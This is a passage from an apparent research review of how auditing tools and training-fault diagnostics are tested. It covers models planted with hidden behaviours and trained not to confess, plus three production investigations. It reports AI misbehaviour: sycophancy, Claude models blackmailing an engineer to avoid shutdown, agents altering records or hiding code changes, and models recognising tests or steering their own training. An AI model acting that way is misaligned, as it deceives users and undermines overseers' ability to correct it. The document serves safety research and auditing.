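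The later unblinded analysis cast doubt on how much the autoencoder had contributed. When Marks and colleagues ran a simple search for text similar in meaning to team 1's sentence, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the query was an example of the behaviour instead of a description, because the simple search usually failed with examples.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They reused the documents but replaced the later training steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited held-out errors. Two methods that had drawn information about the errors from the original model almost never worked on the replica. The original had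 revealed such information in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when made to complete a text about the assistant. One autoencoder feature was active when the replica exploited the errors, but Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team uncover the objective.

### Replacing the teams with an agent

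A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) used such agents to run many audits of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes a programming test without solving the problem.

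The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods. One method showed the model only evasive replies to imitate. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also showed it confessions to avoid, and produced models that confessed less often. Combining the two planting methods with the two kinds of secrecy training for each of 14 behaviours gives the 56 models.

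The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for every model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
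| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once, but they gave the agent no new kind of access. An agent left to itself often failed to use the method. For example, in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

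An agent can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model described it becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. A test of a diagnostic therefore needs to score the tool's output separately from the user's conclusion.

The planting method mattered about as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker secrecy training. When they had used conversations and KTO, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall, text completion with a helper, reached 86.6% in the easier group. This tool makes the model continue raw text, which is close to what training on documents had taught it to do. Anthropic's game also relied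 on documents that stated the secret outright, so its three successes may be weak evidence that audits would find behaviours that arise in other ways.

Some of the audits were only partly blind, because the people who tuned the agent's tools knew the answers, even though the agent did not. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and apparently included those models in the results. They highlight a result from one of the 12, a model that opposes AI regulation, on which autoencoders raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight.

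Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a prompt that lets a blind auditor answer "no hidden quirk". But the prompt also tells the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which could produce false alarms on clean models. Negative controls would show how often that happens.

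### What a blind test of the five stages would change

These audits test whether teams can find what the researchers planted, not whether they can identify which stage of training failed. Anthropic's teams did have to explain what caused the model's odd habit, but the right answer was the model's objective. The researchers had never tried to train the habit away, so no stage of training had failed. A team could give the full correct answer without examining any advantages or updates.

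In a blind test of the five stages, the auditors could know the behaviour and its trigger from the start, because they would be looking for the fault. They would need the training log, the rollouts with their rewards, saved copies of the weights and a budget for reruns. They should also have the code and configuration, as a real developer would, so the planter would have to make each fault look like an ordinary mistake. A setting named "inject fault" would reveal the fault, much as the leftover planning notes helped team 2.

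Auditors can also infer answers from how the faults were chosen. Suppose they receive five runs and know that each stage fails in exactly one of them. An auditor who recognises three of the faults and guesses the other two will get four right on average. If the planter draws the fault for each run independently, the same auditor will average 3.4. The planter should also include some clean runs without saying how many.

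Allowing ten guesses, as AuditBench does, would be useless here because an auditor could name all five stages. With one answer per run and six equally likely possibilities (the five stages and "no fault"), someone guessing at random would get at least five out of ten right only about 1.5% of the time. Ten runs could therefore show that a diagnostic beats chance, but not measure its accuracy well, because a tool that gets five right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had ten models and one team of auditors, and for similar reasons it gives no quantitative detection rates.

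An automated diagnostic could work through hundreds of runs, but the planted faults would have to stay secret. Once researchers publish a benchmark's faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and training data, a later AI auditor may have read about them during its own training. Anthropic's red team graded the reports itself against fixed criteria. In a comparison of several diagnostics, researchers could also partly blind the grader by removing the tools' names from their answers.

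### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

The difference between AuditBench's planting methods may arise simply because some methods produce a stronger behaviour, which is easier to notice. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this by making models that showed the same behaviour about equally often.

They planted three harmless behaviours in small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The models learned false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, or brought up submarines when discussing the military. Six of the seven planting methods were post-hoc, meaning they added the behaviour to a finished model. These used demonstrations, documents or DPO, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, reran the DPO stage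 of OLMo's published training after changing part of the data to fit the behaviour, so the model acquired the behaviour along with everything else that stage normally teaches.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour produced it at similar rates. On prompts with the trigger, nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. On other prompts, the behaviour appeared 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers left a group of submarine models out of the main results because another language model could often guess the behaviour from their ordinary outputs.

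They then tried to recover the behaviours with four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. One was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The integrated version had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score with the oracle and with steering, for every behaviour and both base models. But the ranking of the other methods varied by behaviour. With a third tool, the logit lens, integrated training did not make the Italian-food model especially hard to read.

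The behaviours were even harder to find when models learned them by imitation. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 "students", clean models that imitated the outputs of a planted model from the other family. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in their students, and 5.6% in students of DPO models. This may be because students see only the teacher's fairly normal answers, not the odd-looking data used for planting. Imitating a post-hoc DPO model also takes far less compute than rerunning part of a developer's training.

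Diluting the training data with unrelated data was less reliable. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, the oracle became clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and stayed about as accurate in the other four. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just noise. But the researchers tested shuffling only on the cake behaviour, which their tools rarely found anyway.

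None of the seven methods used reinforcement learning, and a diagnostic based on training logs does not use activations. The planting method could still affect such a diagnostic by changing how a model behaves during training. Models with the same behaviour rate can produce very different shares of mixed groups, as the two-weight policy showed, and Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates but not the shares. A testbed that compares planting methods should match both, and should plant each fault in models made in more than one way.

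### Does the behaviour follow its trigger?

A high behaviour rate on targeted prompts doesn't prove that the trigger matters, because the model may behave the same way without it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposed measuring two rates. The rate r is the share of targeted prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and r_c is the same share for counterfactual prompts, which lack the trigger but are otherwise similar. A well-planted conditional behaviour has a high r and a low r_c.

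In the two-weight policy, the trigger's effect v is the difference between the two rates in log-odds:

v = ln( r / (1 − r) ) − ln( r_c / (1 − r_c) )

With r at 90% and r_c at 1%, v is 6.8. If r_c were 88%, v would be only 0.2, but a test on targeted prompts alone would show 90% in both cases. Such a high r_c would ruin a planted sampling fault, because if a researcher removed the targeted prompts from the second model's training, the remaining prompts would still bring out the behaviour, and training could correct it.

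Wang and colleagues applied the check to medical questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's gender, age or race distort its answers, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they used 1,500 training examples with the trigger and 500 without it, which helped the model learn when not to show the bias. They kept only models that met thresholds for how often the bias appeared with the trigger and without it. Models chosen this way could be used to test a diagnostic that reads training logs. This would avoid the selection bias in RFT-FaultBench, which selected runs by the same signals that the diagnostic would later read.

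Their other measures look for damage to the rest of the model. They cover general knowledge, chat quality, whether a judge can distinguish the model's reasoning from the original's, and whether its internal activity gives away what it was trained on. By their count, 11 earlier studies all reported the behaviour rate, but three of them, including AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery*, reported none of these four. (That is a little harsh on AuditBench, which did check whether its models still followed instructions.)

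Fine-tuning on biased answers reduced the models' medical accuracy considerably, while DPO reduced it much less. Such damage could mislead a test of training stages. If planting a sandbagging habit also erased medical knowledge, reinforcement learning might remove the habit without restoring accuracy. The low accuracy would make the habit seem to have survived, and people using the diagnostic would look for a broken training stage when the model had lost the ability to answer correctly.

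One remedy is to average the planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 barely changed either behaviour rate, and the measures of damage improved. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the threshold. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, a common recommendation, made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons.

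Less damaged models are sometimes easier to audit. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens recovered more of the behaviour from models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among their own models, a related tool revealed more about the race bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models with higher chat quality. These are correlations, so they don't show that damage itself makes a behaviour easier or harder to find.

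### What an easy case can still show

Simple planted models are still useful for rejecting tools. Suppose a tool that works in production would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and a useless tool would pass it 60% of the time. Passing then raises the odds that the tool works by a factor of only about 1.6, while failing lowers them by a factor of eight. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty reduced the agent's success by 11 percentage points even in the easiest group of models. Steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, which misled the agent. This failure is a good reason not to rely on this version of the tool in a harder case.

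The argument only works if the test is easy for the tool. A model that planting has damaged may be easy for a person to figure out but hard to interpret with the logit lens, and a weak agent can fail even with a good tool. Before blaming a diagnostic, researchers should confirm that the records it received contain the answer. Marks and colleagues made a similar check before their game by asking the model directly about the fictional Oxford study. It could list all 52 errors, so team 4 had failed at a task that was possible with its access.

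## Failures traced in production runs, and how far small tests transfer

When a released model misbehaves, nobody has recorded the cause, so the developer can judge a diagnosis only by the evidence behind it and by what happens after a repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three investigations into such failures. In these accounts, neither company reports trying its diagnostic methods on planted faults first.

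### Flattery after an update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

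Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but an example with invented numbers shows how the combination could still reward sycophancy. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a sycophantic answer, and two new signals each add 0.6. The answer then loses 0.4 points overall with either new signal alone, but gains 0.2 with both.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that tested the changes separately. It rolled back to the previous version of the model, which undid all the changes at once. The rollback suggests that something in the update caused the problem, but it can't show that the reward did.

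Retraining several times, leaving out a different change each time, would reveal more, but the results could still mislead. In the example, removing either new signal would stop the sycophancy. If each signal added 1.2 points instead, either alone would be enough to produce it, so when they were removed one at a time, neither would seem to be a cause. With ten changes, there would also be 45 pairs to consider.

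OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other tests and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A diagnostic could not have helped at that point, because nobody had measured the sycophancy it would have had to explain.

### Goblins

The evidence in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is much better. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. A few months later, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in other responses.

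OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields this percentage is 21, with the outputs containing these words scoring higher in 16, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time.

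This comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves, because playful answers may score well and also mention goblins more often. A researcher could check by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in saved outputs and scoring them again, which would require no training.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means equal growth in log-odds. In the two-weight policy, training on targeted prompts alone moves w and v equally, so the log-odds would grow only half as much on plain prompts as on targeted ones. If the Nerdy reward caused all the growth, its effect carried over almost completely to plain prompts. In the health debates, by contrast, a habit survived because a correction did not carry over.

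Equal growth would also occur if something else in training favoured creatures everywhere. A run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no result from one. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If goblins disappear from a model trained after these changes, it will still be unclear how much each change contributed.

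GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common, the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model picks up the habit from them. OpenAI temporarily added an instruction about goblins to Codex's prompt.

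### Blackmail that survived safety training

In the previous two cases, training apparently created or strengthened the unwanted behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a behaviour that training had failed to remove. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour spread from training on other skills, or the safety training left a gap.

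They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The great majority of the safety training was ordinary chat, while in the test scenarios the model acted through tools. In terms of the five stages, training had not sampled the targeted prompts, and what the model learned in chat had not carried over to them.

The most direct test of this explanation kept users' requests the same but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some training environments. The model never needed the tools. Its behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster with these additions. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as "small but significant" in their results but as substantial in their introduction. The test changed the tools and system prompts together, so it does not separate their effects.

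The evidence against the other explanations is uneven. When the researchers trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning on environments designed to make it harmless, the model's alignment kept improving, which makes it less likely that those environments rewarded blackmail. But the run left out reinforcement learning on other skills, such as coding, so it is weak evidence about whether that training had spread the behaviour.

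Kutasov and colleagues added the missing kind of prompt by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a similar temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3%. A tester who stopped after the first attempt might have rejected a diagnosis of missing prompts, even though much of the problem lay in the answers the model had learned to imitate.

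A repair could also seem to work more widely than it did. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This improved the test result as much as training on 28 times as much text from the blackmail-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. A repair test therefore needs to measure the behaviour in situations unlike those used in the repair.

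Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. Of the three investigations, only this one has a reported result from a later production model. Anthropic had also changed other training data, environments and rewards, so the result is stronger evidence for the combined changes than for the diagnosis. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

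### Three claims about transfer

When a diagnostic does well in a small testbed, a developer might conclude that it works in principle on a frontier run, that its thresholds carry over, or that its error rate carries over. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

The case for transfer is strongest when a diagnosis depends on arithmetic. For example, silent groups, in which every response receives the same reward, give GRPO no signal from the reward at any model size. A small test can establish that a tool measures such facts correctly. It is weaker evidence, even in principle, about how far an update will generalise, because that depends on what the model has already learned and no similar rule determines it.

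The right threshold for a diagnostic can change even when the mechanism does not. The simple diagnostic reports deviation if fewer than 10% of targeted groups are mixed. A policy that takes the bad action 99% of the time produces 7.7% mixed groups with eight rollouts per prompt, but 15% with sixteen, so the diagnosis would change because of group size alone. A developer could recalculate this threshold for a new group size, but a threshold learned from the training curves of small models would need new data.

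The error rate depends on the thresholds and also on which faults occur and how clearly they show. As the calculation for unlisted causes showed, a tool could keep the same accuracy on every planted fault and still do much worse in production.

### Where frontier runs differ

The table compares each difference with the most relevant small-scale result. The judgements in the last column are inferences, because no published study appears to have run the same diagnostic on planted faults in both small and frontier models.

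| Difference | Small-scale result | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Clipping became more common during training in two smaller models and less common in two larger ones | Little change in principle, lower for thresholds |
| Several faults at once | In the two-weight policy, repairing one of two faults still left correction at least ten times too slow | Lower, mainly for the error rate |
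| Unlisted causes | DeepFD named listed causes even when the planted cause was not on its list | Lower for the error rate |
| Unknown triggers | Brown and colleagues knew that health questions were the trigger | Lower for all three claims until someone finds the trigger |
| Long agentic episodes | Extra rounds of debate slowed recovery, especially on health | Lower for thresholds |
| Mixed training stages | Maze agents kept preferences from one stage of training through the next | Lower for any tool that reads only the latest stage |
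| Incomplete logs | A frozen update looked healthy without measurements from before and after a batch | Lower, but developers can fix this |
| Models that recognise tests | Models fine-tuned to underperform resisted reinforcement learning | Lower, especially for repair tests |
| Costly reruns | Three repaired and three sham runs gave only modest protection against chance | No change in the diagnosis, but less chance to confirm it |

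The size of a frontier run can also help a developer find small faults that they would miss in a testbed, because 100 times as many independent rollouts make the estimate of a reward gap ten times as precise. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

The production cases support the objection that natural failures can be entangled in ways that no planter chose. The goblins apparently involved a faulty reward, unwanted carry-over and reused outputs. Missing tool use only partly explains the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.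 In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Supervised fine-tuning and pretraining are outside the five stages. A tool limited to those five might correctly report a reward fault for the goblins, or a sampling fault for the blackmail, and still miss part of the cause. Researchers can plant such combinations of causes once they know about them. But they can't use the three published cases to estimate how often failures have several causes, because developers choose which investigations to publish.

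#### Finding the trigger

OpenAI could connect the model's mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality because each user's choice of personality was a recorded setting. A trigger such as the tone of a question would have no ready-made label. The search also began partly by luck, when a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits.

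A diagnostic could search for triggers by comparing many features of the prompts, but it would need a second set of prompts to confirm any match. If it tested 100 irrelevant features at the 5% significance level, it would flag about five by chance. Published testbeds with an obvious trigger don't require this search, so the error rates measured on them are probably too low.

#### Longer episodes and several rounds of training

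OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed while using a model built for long tasks internally, and it paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of such an action, the action will occur in about 0.2% of 20-step episodes and 39% of 5,000-step episodes. Training on short episodes would therefore rarely sample a behaviour that is common in long ones.

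Long episodes also make it harder to link the reward to any one decision. Suppose an episode contains N equally important decisions, each of which is right half the time, and the reward counts the right ones. A diagnostic needs about 9(N − 1) rollouts to detect the effect of one decision at three standard errors. That is 81 rollouts for ten decisions and about 9,000 for a thousand. The diagnostic still works in principle, but a sample size that was generous in a one-step testbed would be far too small.

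When training mixes reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, a behaviour could return even after a developer removed the faulty reward that started it, if fine-tuning continued on outputs that the reward had favoured. A repair test would then wrongly suggest that the reward was not the cause. To find the cause, the diagnostic would have to trace the fine-tuning data back to the model that generated it.

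#### What the records contain

The goblin investigation depended on saved outputs and the score the Nerdy reward gave each one. If OpenAI had saved only a total reward, its researchers would have had to rescore the outputs to find which signal favoured the creatures.

Developers have started to set standards for such records. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls its own version an aspiration. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

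The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the guidelines, developers would check training datasets, tune graders to penalise exploits and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They would also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The datasets, graders and transcripts are relevant to diagnosing sampling, reward and deviation. To diagnose the update, a developer would also need token probabilities, clipping records and saved weights. The article does not list these or mention testing diagnostics on planted faults.

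#### Models that recognise a test

Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. A model could still infer that a scenario is artificial. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, a repair will pass its test even though the bad behaviour continues in normal use.

Small models may rarely suppress their own exploration. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models could reason about doing so if they had enough information about their training. They reasoned this way more often when they picked up that information from the environment than when the system prompt gave it to them. The main limit was how readily they acted on that reasoning.

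A model that acted on such reasoning could disrupt several stages at once. Brown and colleagues suggest that it might show an unwanted behaviour only when necessary, or combine that behaviour with high-reward actions. Jang and colleagues describe a case where the model earns nearly the maximum reward while steering training towards its own preferences, so the reward curve would look healthy. Error rates measured on models that can't do this may underestimate the rates for models that can.

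#### When reruns cost too much

Kutasov and colleagues tested repairs mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which took fewer resources and let them try many versions of a dataset. They say that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning had similar effects. Supervised fine-tuning was a reasonable way to compare training data, but it could not have tested a suspected fault in GRPO's grouping or clipping, because it uses neither.

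Developers also rely on smaller runs when a large one seems too risky. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to assess model behaviour and check its safeguards. Decisions about frontier training therefore depend on some evidence from smaller runs applying to larger ones, whether or not anyone has measured how well diagnostics transfer.

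### Tests that would narrow the gap

None of the developers' accounts proposes the following tests of diagnostics, so they are inferences from the cases and experiments above.

The production cases suggest new types of fault for testing a finished diagnostic. In one, two reward changes are each harmless alone but together favour the unwanted behaviour. In another, a reward favours a verbal habit under one system prompt, and researchers then fine-tune the model's successor on its outputs. Researchers could build both with small models and keep them out of the data used to develop the diagnostic. The second would also show whether such a reward can make a habit grow equally with and without the prompt, as OpenAI's explanation of the goblins requires.

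Accidental faults with a known cause could provide full-scale tests of diagnostics. OpenAI disclosed that in some training runs it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people can monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the mistake would otherwise have caused. A developer could mix records of such runs with records of unaffected ones and give them, unlabelled, to a diagnostic or an outside team. But a diagnostic that missed the fault would not necessarily be a poor one if the fault had no measurable effect.

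Researchers could test the thresholds more systematically by planting the same faults in models of several sizes, say 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. They would set the thresholds on the two smallest and record their predictions before testing the larger ones. A few runs at each size could show whether a signal still changes in the expected direction, but measuring the error rate would take many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, researchers would need about 62 independent runs at each of the two sizes they compared.

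A frontier developer could run such a test on a branch of a real training run. It would copy a saved version of the model and train the copy to have a harmless habit, such as ending answers about gardening with a particular word. It would then try to remove the habit in several branches, each with one stage broken, and in one clean branch. If the main run lasted 10,000 steps, one clean and five faulty branches of 100 steps each would add 6% to the total, not counting the steps needed to plant the habit.

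Developers already test other safeguards in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of its strongest models try to escape their training environment, to check whether containment holds. Planting a fault would likewise test whether the tools that diagnose training work.

Such a branch could show whether the thresholds work at full size, but only for a habit that the clean branch can remove within 100 steps. It could not reproduce a failure that builds up over several generations of models, or one that a model deliberately protects. The developer would also have to keep the branch's outputs out of later training data, because a planted habit could otherwise spread to the next model, as OpenAI describes for the goblins.
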